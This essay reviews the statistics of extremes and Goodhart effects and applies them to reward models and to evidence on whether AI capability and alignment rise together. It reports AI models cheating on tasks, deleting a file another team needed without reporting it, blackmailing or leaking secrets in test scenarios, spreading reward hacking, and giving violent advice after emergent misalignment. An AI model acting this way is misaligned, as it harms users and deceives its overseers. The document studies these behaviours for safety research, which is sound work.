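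People with the most of one trait may not rank highest on a correlated trait because too much of the first does harm. Very tall basketball players might be less agile, for instance. Lewis thinks such trade-offs are common but shows that the pattern can arise without them. Suppose wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). For every ten people at least 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence, there are about 430 at least 3 above. Probably none of the ten is also at least 2 standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, but about ten of the 430 are. The richest person is therefore likely to be in the larger group but not among the ten most intelligent, even though extra intelligence always adds to wealth.

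The effect is easy to calculate for two normally distributed traits with a correlation of 0.8. If someone is x standard deviations above average on the first trait, their position on the second is

y = 0.8x + 0.6z,

where z stands for everything else that affects the second trait and has a standard deviation of 1. (The 0.6 is √(1 − 0.8²).) Someone 4 standard deviations up on the first trait is expected to be 3.2 up on the second, with a spread of 0.6. About 1 person in 32,000 reaches 4 on a given trait, while 1 in 1,500 reaches 3.2. The chance that this person also reaches 4 on the second trait is only 9%.

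Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It doesn't make the first trait useless, because someone at 4 still has a higher expected value on the second trait than someone at 3. As Lewis notes, the top-ranked candidate remains the best bet. (Lewis's own example, in which 4 standard deviations on one trait predict 2 on the other, is for a correlation of 0.5. The essay calls this figure "R-square", which would actually be 0.25.)

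### Tail dependence

Tail dependence measures how often two extremes coincide. Some share of the cases in the top 1% on one measure are also in the top 1% on the other. Tail dependence is the value this share approaches as the cutoff for both measures narrows to the top 0.1%, the top 0.01% and so on. It uses only ranks, so it doesn't depend on the units or the distribution of either measure alone.

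The table shows these shares for three pairs of measures. The t-distribution is bell-shaped like the normal distribution but has heavier tails, and it gets closer to the normal distribution as a parameter called its degrees of freedom increases.

| Cutoff on both measures | Normal, correlation 0.8 | Normal, correlation 0.5 | t with 4 degrees of freedom, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 10 | 56% | 32% | 38% |
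| Top 1 in 100 | 38% | 13% | 29% |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 5% | 26% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 19% | 2% | 26% |
| Top 1 in a million | 10% | 0.5% | 25% |
| Limit (tail dependence) | 0 | 0 | 25% |

Beyond the top 1 in 1,000, the t-distributed pair with a correlation of 0.5 is more tightly linked than the normal pair with a correlation of 0.8.

The equation above explains the zero for the normal pair. Someone who is t standard deviations above average on the first trait reaches t on the second only if z is at least (t − 0.8t)/0.6, or t/3. They need a z of 1 if t is 3, 2 if t is 6, and 3 if t is 9. The required z grows without limit as t rises, so the chance of reaching it falls towards zero. The same is true for any correlation below 1, although the chance falls more slowly when the correlation is higher.

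A tail dependence of zero doesn't mean that extremes are unrelated, as Malevergne and Sornette (2002) warn in *Tail Dependence of Factor Models*. In the first column, a case in the top millionth on one measure still has a 10% chance of being in the top millionth on the other, which is 100,000 times the chance if the measures were unrelated.

To get a t-distributed pair, start with a normal pair and multiply both values by the same random number, which is occasionally very large. If one value is extreme, this shared multiplier is probably large, so the other value is likely to be extreme too. *The t copula with Multiple Parameters of Degrees of Freedom* (2007) gives the tail dependence for correlation ρ and ν degrees of freedom as

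λ = 2 × T(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))),

where T(x) is the probability that a t-distributed value with ν + 1 degrees of freedom is below x. For ν = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the value in the outer brackets is −1.29. T is then about 0.127, and λ is about 0.25.

With ν = 4 and zero correlation, the formula still gives 0.08. *Investigating Extreme Dependences* concludes from such cases that correlation and tail dependence have no general relation. But the shared multiplier also enlarges negative values, so if the correlation is zero and the first value is extremely high, the second is as likely to be extremely low as extremely high.

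A test of ordinary size often can't show whether a pair of correlated measures is normal or t-distributed. In a sample of 1,000 cases, ten are in the top 1% on the first measure. With a correlation of 0.5, an average of 1.3 of those ten are also in the top 1% on the second measure if the pair is normal, and 2.9 if it is t-distributed. That difference is often too small to detect in one sample, but the chance that a case in the top millionth on the first measure is also in the top millionth on the second is more than 50 times higher if the pair is t-distributed. Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann (1999) gave risk managers a similar warning in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management*. They used counterexamples to show that several common beliefs about correlation are true only for the normal distribution and its relatives.

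The correlation among top scorers alone can give a misleading picture of how traits are related at the extremes. For two jointly normal traits with an overall correlation of 0.8, the correlation is 0.41 among cases at least 2 standard deviations above the mean on the first trait and 0.28 among those at least 4 above. The relationship between the traits is the same throughout, and the correlation falls only because the top scorers differ so little on the first trait. *Some Remarks on T-copulas* (2010) shows that, as the cutoff rises, this correlation tends to 0 for normal variables but to 1 for variables with power-law tails, in which values ten times as large are always rarer by about the same factor.

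Selection can even reverse a correlation. A reader of Lewis's essay gave the example of SAT scores, which American universities use in admissions. Maths and verbal scores correlate positively overall but negatively within a given university, because most of its students have similar total scores. If developers released only models with a good enough combination of capability and safety, comparing the released models could show a false trade-off between the two.

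### What ties extremes together

Malevergne and Sornette studied a common source of tail dependence, in which one quantity partly drives another. Their example is a share price that follows the stock market:

share return = β × market return + noise.

If the market return has a normal distribution, the tail dependence is zero, even when the noise is small. The researchers extend this result to every driver whose tail falls faster than a power law. That is slightly too broad, because an exponentially distributed driver with small, bounded noise does create tail dependence.

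If both the driver and the noise have power-law tails, the heavier tail determines what happens at the extremes. When the driver's tail is heavier, the tail dependence is 1, because almost every extreme share return comes from an extreme market return. When the noise has the heavier tail, it is 0. (The paper prints these two results the wrong way round.) When both follow t-distributions with ν degrees of freedom and the noise is σ times as widely spread as the driver, the tail dependence is

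1/(1 + (σ/β)^ν).

For ν = 4, this is 0.76 at a correlation of 0.8 and 0.10 at a correlation of 0.5. The shared multiplier described earlier gives 0.49 and 0.25 for the same correlations, so the value depends on how the two measures are connected, even when both are known to have heavy tails.

The researchers compared their formula with daily share prices from 1962 to 2000. The formula agreed well with how often the shares had large losses on the market's ten worst days, although the October 1987 crash appeared to be an outlier.

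Extremes can also coincide because one success leads to the next. *Why the tails (sometimes) don’t come apart*, a newsletter essay from May 2026, uses Arnold Schwarzenegger as an example. His bodybuilding titles led to a documentary that helped him get film roles, and his fame as an actor helped him become governor of California. The essay estimates that if about 100,000 elite positions went to people at random, about one person in the world would be elite in two fields, but it counts around 50 such people. The author chose the fields and the people after the fact, so the comparison is only illustrative.

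The essay then asks the same question about AI. As training makes a model extremely helpful, its willingness to accept correction might lag behind, rise too, or give way to flattery and deception. There is some evidence that traits can change together. When researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, it also began giving malicious advice on unrelated subjects. The essay leaves open which of the three outcomes to expect and suggests measuring how often extremely helpful models accept correction. Correlations between models' ordinary test results, which the next section covers, can't answer the question on their own.

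The essay makes one mathematical mistake that exaggerates how much correlated measures diverge at the extremes. It claims that among n cases, the chance that the same case is highest on both of two correlated normal measures approaches 1/n, the chance for unrelated measures. The true chance falls much more slowly, roughly as n to the power −(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation. For a correlation of 0.8, the exponent is −1/9, so among a million people, the same person would be highest on both measures something like one time in ten.

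### Selecting hard on an imperfect score

Developers also look for extreme cases deliberately, by training a model to get high scores or by releasing the version with the best results. Optimising a measure in this way can weaken its link to the goal. This is called a Goodhart effect, after Goodhart's law, which is usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

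The simplest mathematical version is

score = goal + error.

Suppose the goal is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the error is independent of it with a standard deviation of 0.75. The score and the goal then have a correlation of 0.8. The table shows the average goal among the cases with the highest scores, first for a normal error and then for a t-distributed error with 4 degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation.

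| Cases selected by score | Average goal, normal error | Average goal, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 10 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Top 1 in 100 | 2.13 | 1.73 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 2.69 | 1.20 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 3.17 | 0.60 |
| Top 1 in a million | 3.96 | 0.18 |

With the normal error, stricter selection always raises the goal, though the score rises faster. With the heavy-tailed error, stricter selection raises the goal only until about the top 1%, after which the goal falls back towards its average without selection.

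Whether a very high score indicates a high value of the goal depends on the most likely way to reach that score. If the goal and the error are both normal with the same spread, a total of 10 standard deviations is far more likely to be 5 + 5 than 0 + 10, because a single value of 10 is so improbable. Selecting for high totals therefore raises both parts. If the error instead has a power-law tail, an error of 10 with an ordinary goal is much more likely than two moderately large values. Selecting for the highest totals then mostly selects for large errors and does little to raise the goal.

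Picking the best of ten versions of a model corresponds to the first row of the table, where the kind of error makes no difference. Training that searches among millions of possible answers may be closer to the last row, and a developer can't predict what will happen there from the first row.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove similar results for several other distributions in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. When the goal has an upper limit and the error is exponential, the average goal rises to a plateau as selection gets stricter, which they call a weak Goodhart effect. If the error instead has a power-law tail, the average goal rises and then falls, and the correlation between score and goal becomes negative among the top scorers, which they call a strong Goodhart effect. The correlation reverses because a case with a lower goal needs a larger error to pass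 the cutoff, and the larger a power-law error has to be, the further it typically exceeds the size it needed.

If both the goal and the error have power-law tails, the heavier tail again dominates the highest scores. When the goal's tail is heavier, the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers approaches 1, so the score becomes a better guide as selection gets stricter. Heavy tails are therefore a problem only when the error's tail is the heavier one.

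El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a rough limit on how strictly to select. For a correlation of ρ, they advise selecting at least a share √(1/ρ² − 1) of candidates. This is 48% for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. But the rule is not reliable. For the correlation of 0.8 in the table, it gives 75%, yet the goal keeps improving until selection reaches about the top 1%, even with the heavy-tailed error. In one of their own examples, the rule gives 1 in 256, but the harm starts only at about 1 in 4 million.

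### Rewards for language models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to get high rewards from it. The reward is the score, human preference is the goal, and the reward model's mistakes are the error. To limit the damage from those mistakes, developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the model's answers have changed from those of the original model.

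*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail if the reward has a heavy tail. Suppose the original model gets a reward above t with probability 1/t³, so that rewards above 1,000 occur once in a billion answers. If training makes them occur once in 100 answers, the average reward rises by at least 10 points, and the KL divergence is about 0.15. Making rewards above a million occur once in 100,000 answers also raises the average by at least 10 points, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. By choosing ever rarer and higher rewards, the trainer can raise the average as far as they like while the penalty shrinks towards zero. If rewards above t had probability e⁻ᵗ instead, either change would produce a KL divergence of about 10.

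A model trained this way behaves almost exactly like the original, except that it very occasionally gives an answer that receives an enormous, undeserved reward. Kwa and colleagues call the result "catastrophic" because the model satisfies human preferences no better than it did before training, even though the reward is huge. They don't mean that the model causes a disaster.

The proof shows that such models exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with the usual penalty, the reward and the KL divergence would more likely both grow, which could also improve results on the intended goal. They consider failure more likely when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed level, as some do. Capping the reward would prevent the problem but can create another. For example, a trading program with a capped reward would have no incentive to avoid losses or seek gains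 beyond the cap.

Kwa and colleagues conclude that when the error has a light tail and is independent of the goal, the goal rises without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty, provided the goal has no upper limit.

Tests on two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion, examined which case is more realistic. Both models scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The smaller model's rewards and Starling's rewards for the chat model's texts looked roughly normal, with light tails. Starling's rewards for the random strings were ambiguous because of an outlier.

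The researchers also searched directly for texts with unusually high rewards. The best one scored 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3, but the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A model that wrote this text 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, at a KL divergence of 13.

This is reassuring about those two reward models, but their tails could still be heavy further out. A sample of 16,000 texts contains almost no information about rewards that occur once in a million answers, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. The reward's tail is also only indirect evidence about the error's tail. Both models are small by current standards, and developers now also train on other rewards, such as whether a program passes its tests.

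A 2022 result suggests that light-tailed errors aren't enough. Researchers at OpenAI found that training too hard against small reward models makes the answers worse by the true standard. This shouldn't happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal. OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, but Kwa and colleagues think the errors more likely depended on the goal.

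### Errors that depend on the goal

Critics call the assumption of independence implausible, and Kwa and colleagues agree that real reward models seem to violate it. Measures tend to fail in particular kinds of situations. For example, an expert may judge ordinary research proposals accurately but rate one very highly because an AI system wrote it to manipulate the expert. The rating is then wrong because of the specific way the proposal is bad, so the error is not independent of the proposal's quality.

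Some of the results don't need independence. The proof that a heavy-tailed reward can defeat the KL penalty works however the error and the goal are related. Another result comes from Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart’s law*. They assume that the goal and the error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. Among cases that score above a high cutoff m, the average goal is then approximately

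m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

They require the goal to vary more than the error, which guarantees that a + c, the covariance of the score and the goal, is positive. So if the goal and error are jointly normal, any positive correlation between score and goal in typical cases is enough for the goal to keep rising under selection. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this a "benign" Goodhart effect because the goal does so even though the correlation among the selected cases goes to zero.

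The more general claim that light-tailed errors are safe is false. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the goal has a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 in ordinary cases, where the goal is within 1 of its average, and zero in exceptional cases. The error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of the goal. Yet a score of 6 or more comes from an ordinary case about a million times as often as from an exceptional one. As selection becomes stricter, the average goal levels off at 1. The paper gives the limit as 0, but either way the goal stops improving. If the error had a standard deviation of 2 in every case, the average goal would rise without limit, so making the score more accurate for the best cases makes selection less useful.

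Independent error also keeps selection from lowering the average goal, because a case with a higher goal is always at least as likely to pass the cutoff. Selection can lower the average when the error depends on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which cases with low goals tend to have larger errors, and strict selection drives the goal towards its minimum. The score can still follow the goal closely in typical cases if the errors are usually small. Surprisingly, the goal falls faster in this example when the error has a lighter tail.

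El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the outcome can be even worse if the goal has no minimum. In their example, the error has the same mean and variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is slightly heavier when the goal is worse. Selecting on the score then drives the goal towards minus infinity. A tester who checked only the average size of the errors would miss this problem, even if they checked good and bad cases separately.

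Measuring the tail of the score is therefore not enough to show that selection is safe. Testers also need to check the goal directly in the highest-scoring cases, where the measure is most likely to be wrong. This is difficult when the goal depends on what happens after release, because an algorithm can change the people who use it. For example, El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation system whose users came to prefer whatever they had already seen. The developer's test underestimated this effect. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the test score and users' real satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the best test score achieved a satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version.

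## Whether capability and alignment rise together in tested models

More capable AI models score better on some tests of alignment, worse on others and about the same on the rest. Alignment is how far a model does what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching or it is under pressure. If capability and alignment reliably rose together, a developer could treat better results on ordinary benchmarks as some evidence of safety.

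Ren and colleagues found in *Safetywashing* (2024) that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. They warned that developers can therefore present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. One such benchmark is TruthfulQA, which uses 817 questions to test whether a model repeats falsehoods. A model that knows more facts will probably do better on it, whether or not it is more honest. But Petrova and Burden point out in *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) that scores on MACHIAVELLI, which measures unethical behaviour in text-based games, correlated negatively with capability.

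### One factor behind 37 behaviours

Petrova and Burden tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios. The scenarios cover 37 behaviours, including flattery, strategic deception and accepting corrections, and many put the model under pressure over several turns. In one, a user defends a flawed business plan by claiming experience with a startup accelerator, and the model passes if it sticks to its criticism. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each model's behaviour from 1 (failure) to 5 (exemplary). The models' average scores ranged from 2.92 for Mistral Large 3 to 4.66 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

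The researchers then used factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations among many measured ones. Psychologists use it on intelligence tests, where people who do well on one kind of problem tend to do well on the others, and they call the common factor g. The version used here, principal component analysis, combines the 37 scores into one weighted sum that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. If the 37 behaviours were perfectly correlated, this first component would explain 100% of the variance. In random data of the same size, it would explain more than about 14% only one time in twenty.

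The first component explained 60.2% of the variance, and the second explained only 7.8%. About 95% of the correlations between pairs of behaviours were positive, with an average of 0.54. Models that deceived less also tended to flatter less, protect privacy better and resist manipulation better. These correlations describe how models rank against each other, so even the best model can have weak spots. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for example, averaged 4.88 on safety but 4.03 on robustness to attacks such as jailbreaks.

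A behaviour's loading is its correlation with the common factor. Self-preservation had the only negative loading, −0.11, while the others ranged from 0.23 for sandbagging (hiding one's abilities) to 0.96 for strategic deception. Higher scores mean better behaviour on every measure, so a negative loading should mean that better-aligned models do slightly worse on self-preservation. Petrova and Burden instead read it as a sign that better-aligned models preserve themselves less. Neither reading has much support, because a correlation of −0.11 explains about 1% of the variance and could easily arise by chance with 24 models. A model's general score is a poor guide to self-preservation, which is one of the behaviours that worry safety researchers most.

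The common factor may also come partly from the grading. On 50 scenarios that people also graded, Claude's scores correlated at 0.84 with the human scores. But Claude and the human graders rarely agreed on which specific faults a model had committed (an F1 score of 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1). If Claude's general impression of a reply influences its score for the behaviour being tested, the 37 scores will correlate more than the behaviours do.

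The correlation may also come from differences between developers. A company that works hard to prevent deception probably also works hard to prevent flattery, so its models will do well on both even if training against one doesn't affect the other. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that they can't rule this out with their data.

The general factor also correlates with capability. The correlation was 0.72 across the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Capability therefore accounts for about half of the variance in the factor. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.4 to 0.9, and may be too narrow because it treats models from the same developer as independent.

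### Links that change with the test and the models

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found no such stable link. They measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, two exams of general and scientific knowledge. They compared those scores with how often a model completed simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, how often it avoided blackmail or leaking secrets in 100 decisions in fictional scenarios, and how well it resisted harmful requests wrapped in three known jailbreaks. They later added more models for the last two measures. The table shows rank correlations, which use only the order of the models.

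| Correlation of capability with | Original models | Original and added models |
|---|---|---|
| Completing customer-service tasks | +0.60 (20 models) | Not repeated |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

Among the original 21 models, the more capable ones tended to blackmail or leak more often, with large exceptions. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 1% of decisions and Mistral Large in 85%, although o3-mini scores much higher on GPQA. Among the 19 added models, the correlation between capability and the rate of blackmail or leaking was +0.07, with a 95% confidence interval of very roughly −0.4 to +0.5. The correlation was +0.54 for the first six of those 19 and +0.01 for the other 13. The data are too sparse to show that the link differs between the two groups, or that any link exists.

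Small groups of models can easily produce a false pattern. In an early comparison of seven models, Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between two safety tests, R-Judge and AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. R-Judge asks a model to read records of other agents' work and say which are unsafe, and the researchers looked at how often it correctly recognised the harmless ones. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task the model carries out. When they compared 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. They then picked seven of the 18 at random many times, and a quarter of the picks gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Two unrelated rankings of seven models would do this about 27% of the time.

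The scoring rules also affect the result. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which favours weak models. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of the 18 models by this measure but had one of the lowest GPQA scores, so some of its apparent safety may come from failing at the tasks rather than refusing them. Petrova and Burden's scale favours capable models, because its top grade requires a reply that is "appropriate and helpful", which a more capable model is better able to produce. This could explain part of the gap between their correlation of 0.72 and the much lower ones in the table, though the two groups of researchers also tested different models and measured capability differently.

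Even within one test, the correlation with capability depends on which score is used. R-Judge's official score has a correlation of +0.76 with MMLU, but the share of harmless records that a model recognises as harmless has a correlation of only +0.16. The official score is also a strange measure of judgement, because a program that labelled every record "unsafe" would get 0.69, which is better than five of the 21 models tested.

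Wang and colleagues did find a smaller group of safety measures that rise together. After they adjusted for capability, AgentHarm scores correlated at +0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks, but only +0.13 with avoiding blackmail and leaks. AgentHarm and the jailbreak tests both measure whether a model helps with harmful requests, so their agreement isn't surprising. Refusal of such requests seems to predict much less well what a model will do on its own initiative, although with only 19 models the difference between these correlations is uncertain.

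### Differences between developers

A model's developer predicted its safety better than its capability did. After the adjustment for capability, the developer accounted for roughly 34% of the variation in models' ranks on blackmail and leaking, and 57% on jailbreaks. Squaring the correlations for the larger groups suggests that capability accounts for about 3% and 12%. Among models from the same developer, the correlation between capability and safety averaged −0.14 for blackmail and leaking and +0.26 for jailbreaks. Most developers contributed only a few models, and the knowledge exams may miss abilities that matter for agents, so these figures don't show what causes the differences.

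Those models are now at least a year old, but recent ones also differ widely. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and has tested 20 models in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

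| Models | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The seven models that cheated least all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also make some of the most capable models. This could reflect a positive link between capability and alignment, or equally a difference between developers. Among models from the same developer, Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. But each developer may have improved its safety training at the same time as its models' abilities, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of capability either.

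This ranking holds only partly on the tracker's other tests. GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon rank in the same order for cheating and for resisting jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. But the newest Gemini models are among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. A buyer who chose an agent by its cheating rate could therefore miss the one that best resists these attacks.

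The rates are also averages, so two agents with the same rate may fail in very different ways, as Models A and B do in the first section. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between the leading models mean little.

Cheating can do more harm as models improve, even if it doesn't become more frequent. In its tests of cybersecurity skills, UK AISI counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly forbid. The Decoder, a news site, reports that every leading model the institute tested tried to cheat. The institute warns that more capable models could find methods that are harder to detect and more damaging.

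### How training could bundle traits

Training a model to behave badly in one narrow area can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. This effect, called emergent misalignment, is one reason to think that traits are connected inside a model. The best-known case is Betley and colleagues' experiment with insecure code, mentioned in the previous section. Their version of GPT-4o told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. Other researchers have since produced similar effects by training models on wrong advice or rewarding them for cheating on harmless tasks.

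*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes several competing explanations. The training may strengthen a bad character, or "persona", that the model already learned from its original data, and some researchers have found patterns of internal activity that seem to correspond to one. The model may instead infer an intention from the examples, since somebody who keeps handing over insecure code without a warning probably means harm. A third group of explanations concerns the training process itself. Experiments have not yet shown which explanation is correct, partly because each has support from different models and data.

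Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause misbehaviour beyond the subject of the training data, then tested the models for eight kinds of misbehaviour on other subjects. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control versions on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no increase in misbehaviour, so the bad answers were responsible. But models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour often misbehaved in different ways. Earlier researchers had found that training on insecure code tends to make models seek control and violate privacy, whereas training on wrong advice makes them give directly harmful recommendations.

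Some remedies only hide the problem. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and colleagues (2026) in which treated models passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when triggered by a particular context.

Good behaviour can spread beyond the fields in which a model is trained. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used realistic conversations to train OpenAI models in traits such as truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and willingness to accept correction. OpenAI says the conversations covered fields including health, science and education, and put the model under uncertainty, pressure or competing incentives. The trained models improved on dozens of benchmarks of good behaviour, including in fields that the training had not covered, and kept much of this improvement when testers tried to make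 them misbehave. Although these results are still benchmark averages, they are better evidence of a real connection than a correlation across companies' models, because the researchers changed the training themselves.

Reinforcement learning may also favour general traits over specific ones. The model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour in high-reward attempts more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures how strongly different training pressures make a trait more or less common. One prediction is that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

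A much simpler calculation than theirs shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a model makes 10,000 successful training attempts, and each one strengthens the habits that helped by one unit. If the attempts are split evenly among 10 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind gains 1,000 units, while a habit that helps on all of them, such as working out what the grader will reward, gains 10,000. With 1,000 kinds of task, the trick gains only 10 units and the general habit still gains 10,000. The same arithmetic applies to good general habits, such as checking one's work or admitting mistakes, so which habits gain most depends on what the graders reward.

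*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, similarly suggests that training may favour a single goal that applies in every context, because more situations reinforce it. A model that pursued reward only to serve a hidden long-term goal would also have such a goal, but it would need an extra step of reasoning about when to stop seeking reward. If training never uses that step, it may fade. The essay *Physics of RL* describes the opposite extreme, a model that memorises a good action for each training environment and so has no general trait, good or bad, to carry over to new situations.

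Experiments have produced mixed results on how often reward-seeking emerges. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each version that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader would reward. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The two models differ in many ways, so the second result doesn't refute the first, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seekers.

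### Comparing models and comparing situations

A correlation across models can be the opposite of the relationship within one model. People who type fast usually make fewer mistakes than people who type slowly, because they have had more practice, but each typist makes more mistakes when typing faster. Similarly, more capable models might behave better on average because their developers train them more carefully, while each model behaves worse on the tasks that are hardest for it.

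The studies above can't rule this out. Petrova and Burden used about 24 scenarios per behaviour, so each score is an average over a short list. The average correlation between behaviours was 0.54, which is compatible with very different amounts of tail dependence, and 24 models are far too few to measure that dependence. Strong selection for high alignment scores could also weaken the link through a Goodhart effect.

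The closest evidence about changes within a model comes from experiments on groups of agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. If the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% of the teammates who saw it cheated too. On a new problem with no record of anyone cheating, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record.

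The models' weights stayed the same throughout, so one model can have a low or a high rate of cheating depending on what it has just seen. A single alignment score averages over such situations in whatever proportions the test includes them. But Vaid varied the other agents around each agent, not the agents' capability, so the results don't show whether a model behaves worse when it is at its most capable.

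An experiment to measure that could work as follows:

1. Choose one model and build tasks that range from trivial to the limit of its abilities, with many more very hard ones than people normally give it. Rate the difficulty by how long each task would take a skilled person. Include a forbidden shortcut in every task, and vary how much harm the shortcuts would do.
2. For each run, decide at random whether the model gets a small or a large allowance of reasoning and tools. This changes what the model can do without changing its training.
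3. Record each violation and its severity from the computer logs. The model's own account is less reliable, because a more capable run may also be better at hiding a violation.
4. Use the results from ordinary tasks to forecast how often and how severely the model will break the rules on tasks harder than 99% of those in normal use. Publish the forecast before running those tasks.
5. Compare the forecast with what happens, separately for the two allowances.

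The number of runs is manageable. If the forecast is one violation in 1,000 runs, 3,000 independent runs on the hardest tasks would give the researchers about an 80% chance of detecting a rate three times as high. A random sample of normal tasks would need 300,000 runs to include that many hard ones. But runs on the same task tend to fail together. If the researchers ran 300 tasks ten times each and the results within a task had a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 runs would be only as informative as about 1,600 independent ones. They would then need almost twice as many tasks to have the same chance of detection.

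Giving the model a larger reasoning allowance could reduce cheating by helping it finish hard tasks honestly, but could also increase cheating by helping it find and use shortcuts. To separate these effects, some of the tasks should have no honest solution. If the larger allowance reduces violations on the solvable tasks but increases them on the unsolvable ones, the model behaves well mainly because it can usually succeed without breaking the rules. The tasks would also have to resemble real work closely enough that the model rarely suspects a test, which it may do more often when it has more room to reason.

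Repeating the experiment on 20 or more models would also test the general factor. Researchers could rank the models by their behaviour on ordinary tasks and check whether the order stays the same on the hardest tasks. They should do this within each developer's models as well as across developers, because a few companies' training methods could otherwise again account for most of the agreement between the two rankings.

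## What test results should change in forecasts of advanced AI

Before the results of such an experiment are available, forecasters have to decide how much the existing test results should change their minds. That depends on how likely a dangerous model was to fail the tests.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous under rare conditions. The model then passes average-case tests. Safe models always pass these tests, and dangerous ones pass 95% of the time, because the tests seldom include the rare conditions. Of 1,000 models like this one, 100 would be dangerous, and 95 of those would pass along with the 900 safe ones. A model that passes therefore has a 95 in 995 chance of being dangerous, or about 9.5%. If dangerous models passed only 20% of the time, the chance would be 20 in 920, or about 2.2%.

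The general rule is

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the chance that a dangerous model gets this result, divided by the chance that a safe model does. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. To lower it to 1%, the ratio has to be 1/11, so a dangerous model could have at most a 9% chance of passing. To lower it to 0.1%, a dangerous model could have at most a 0.9% chance.

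More tests help only if a dangerous model might fail the later ones after passing the first. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and a dangerous model passes each set of tests 95% of the time. If the model passes ten independent sets, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 6.2%. If all ten sets leave out the same dangerous condition, a model that passes the first will pass the rest, and the chance stays at the 9.5% reached after the first set.

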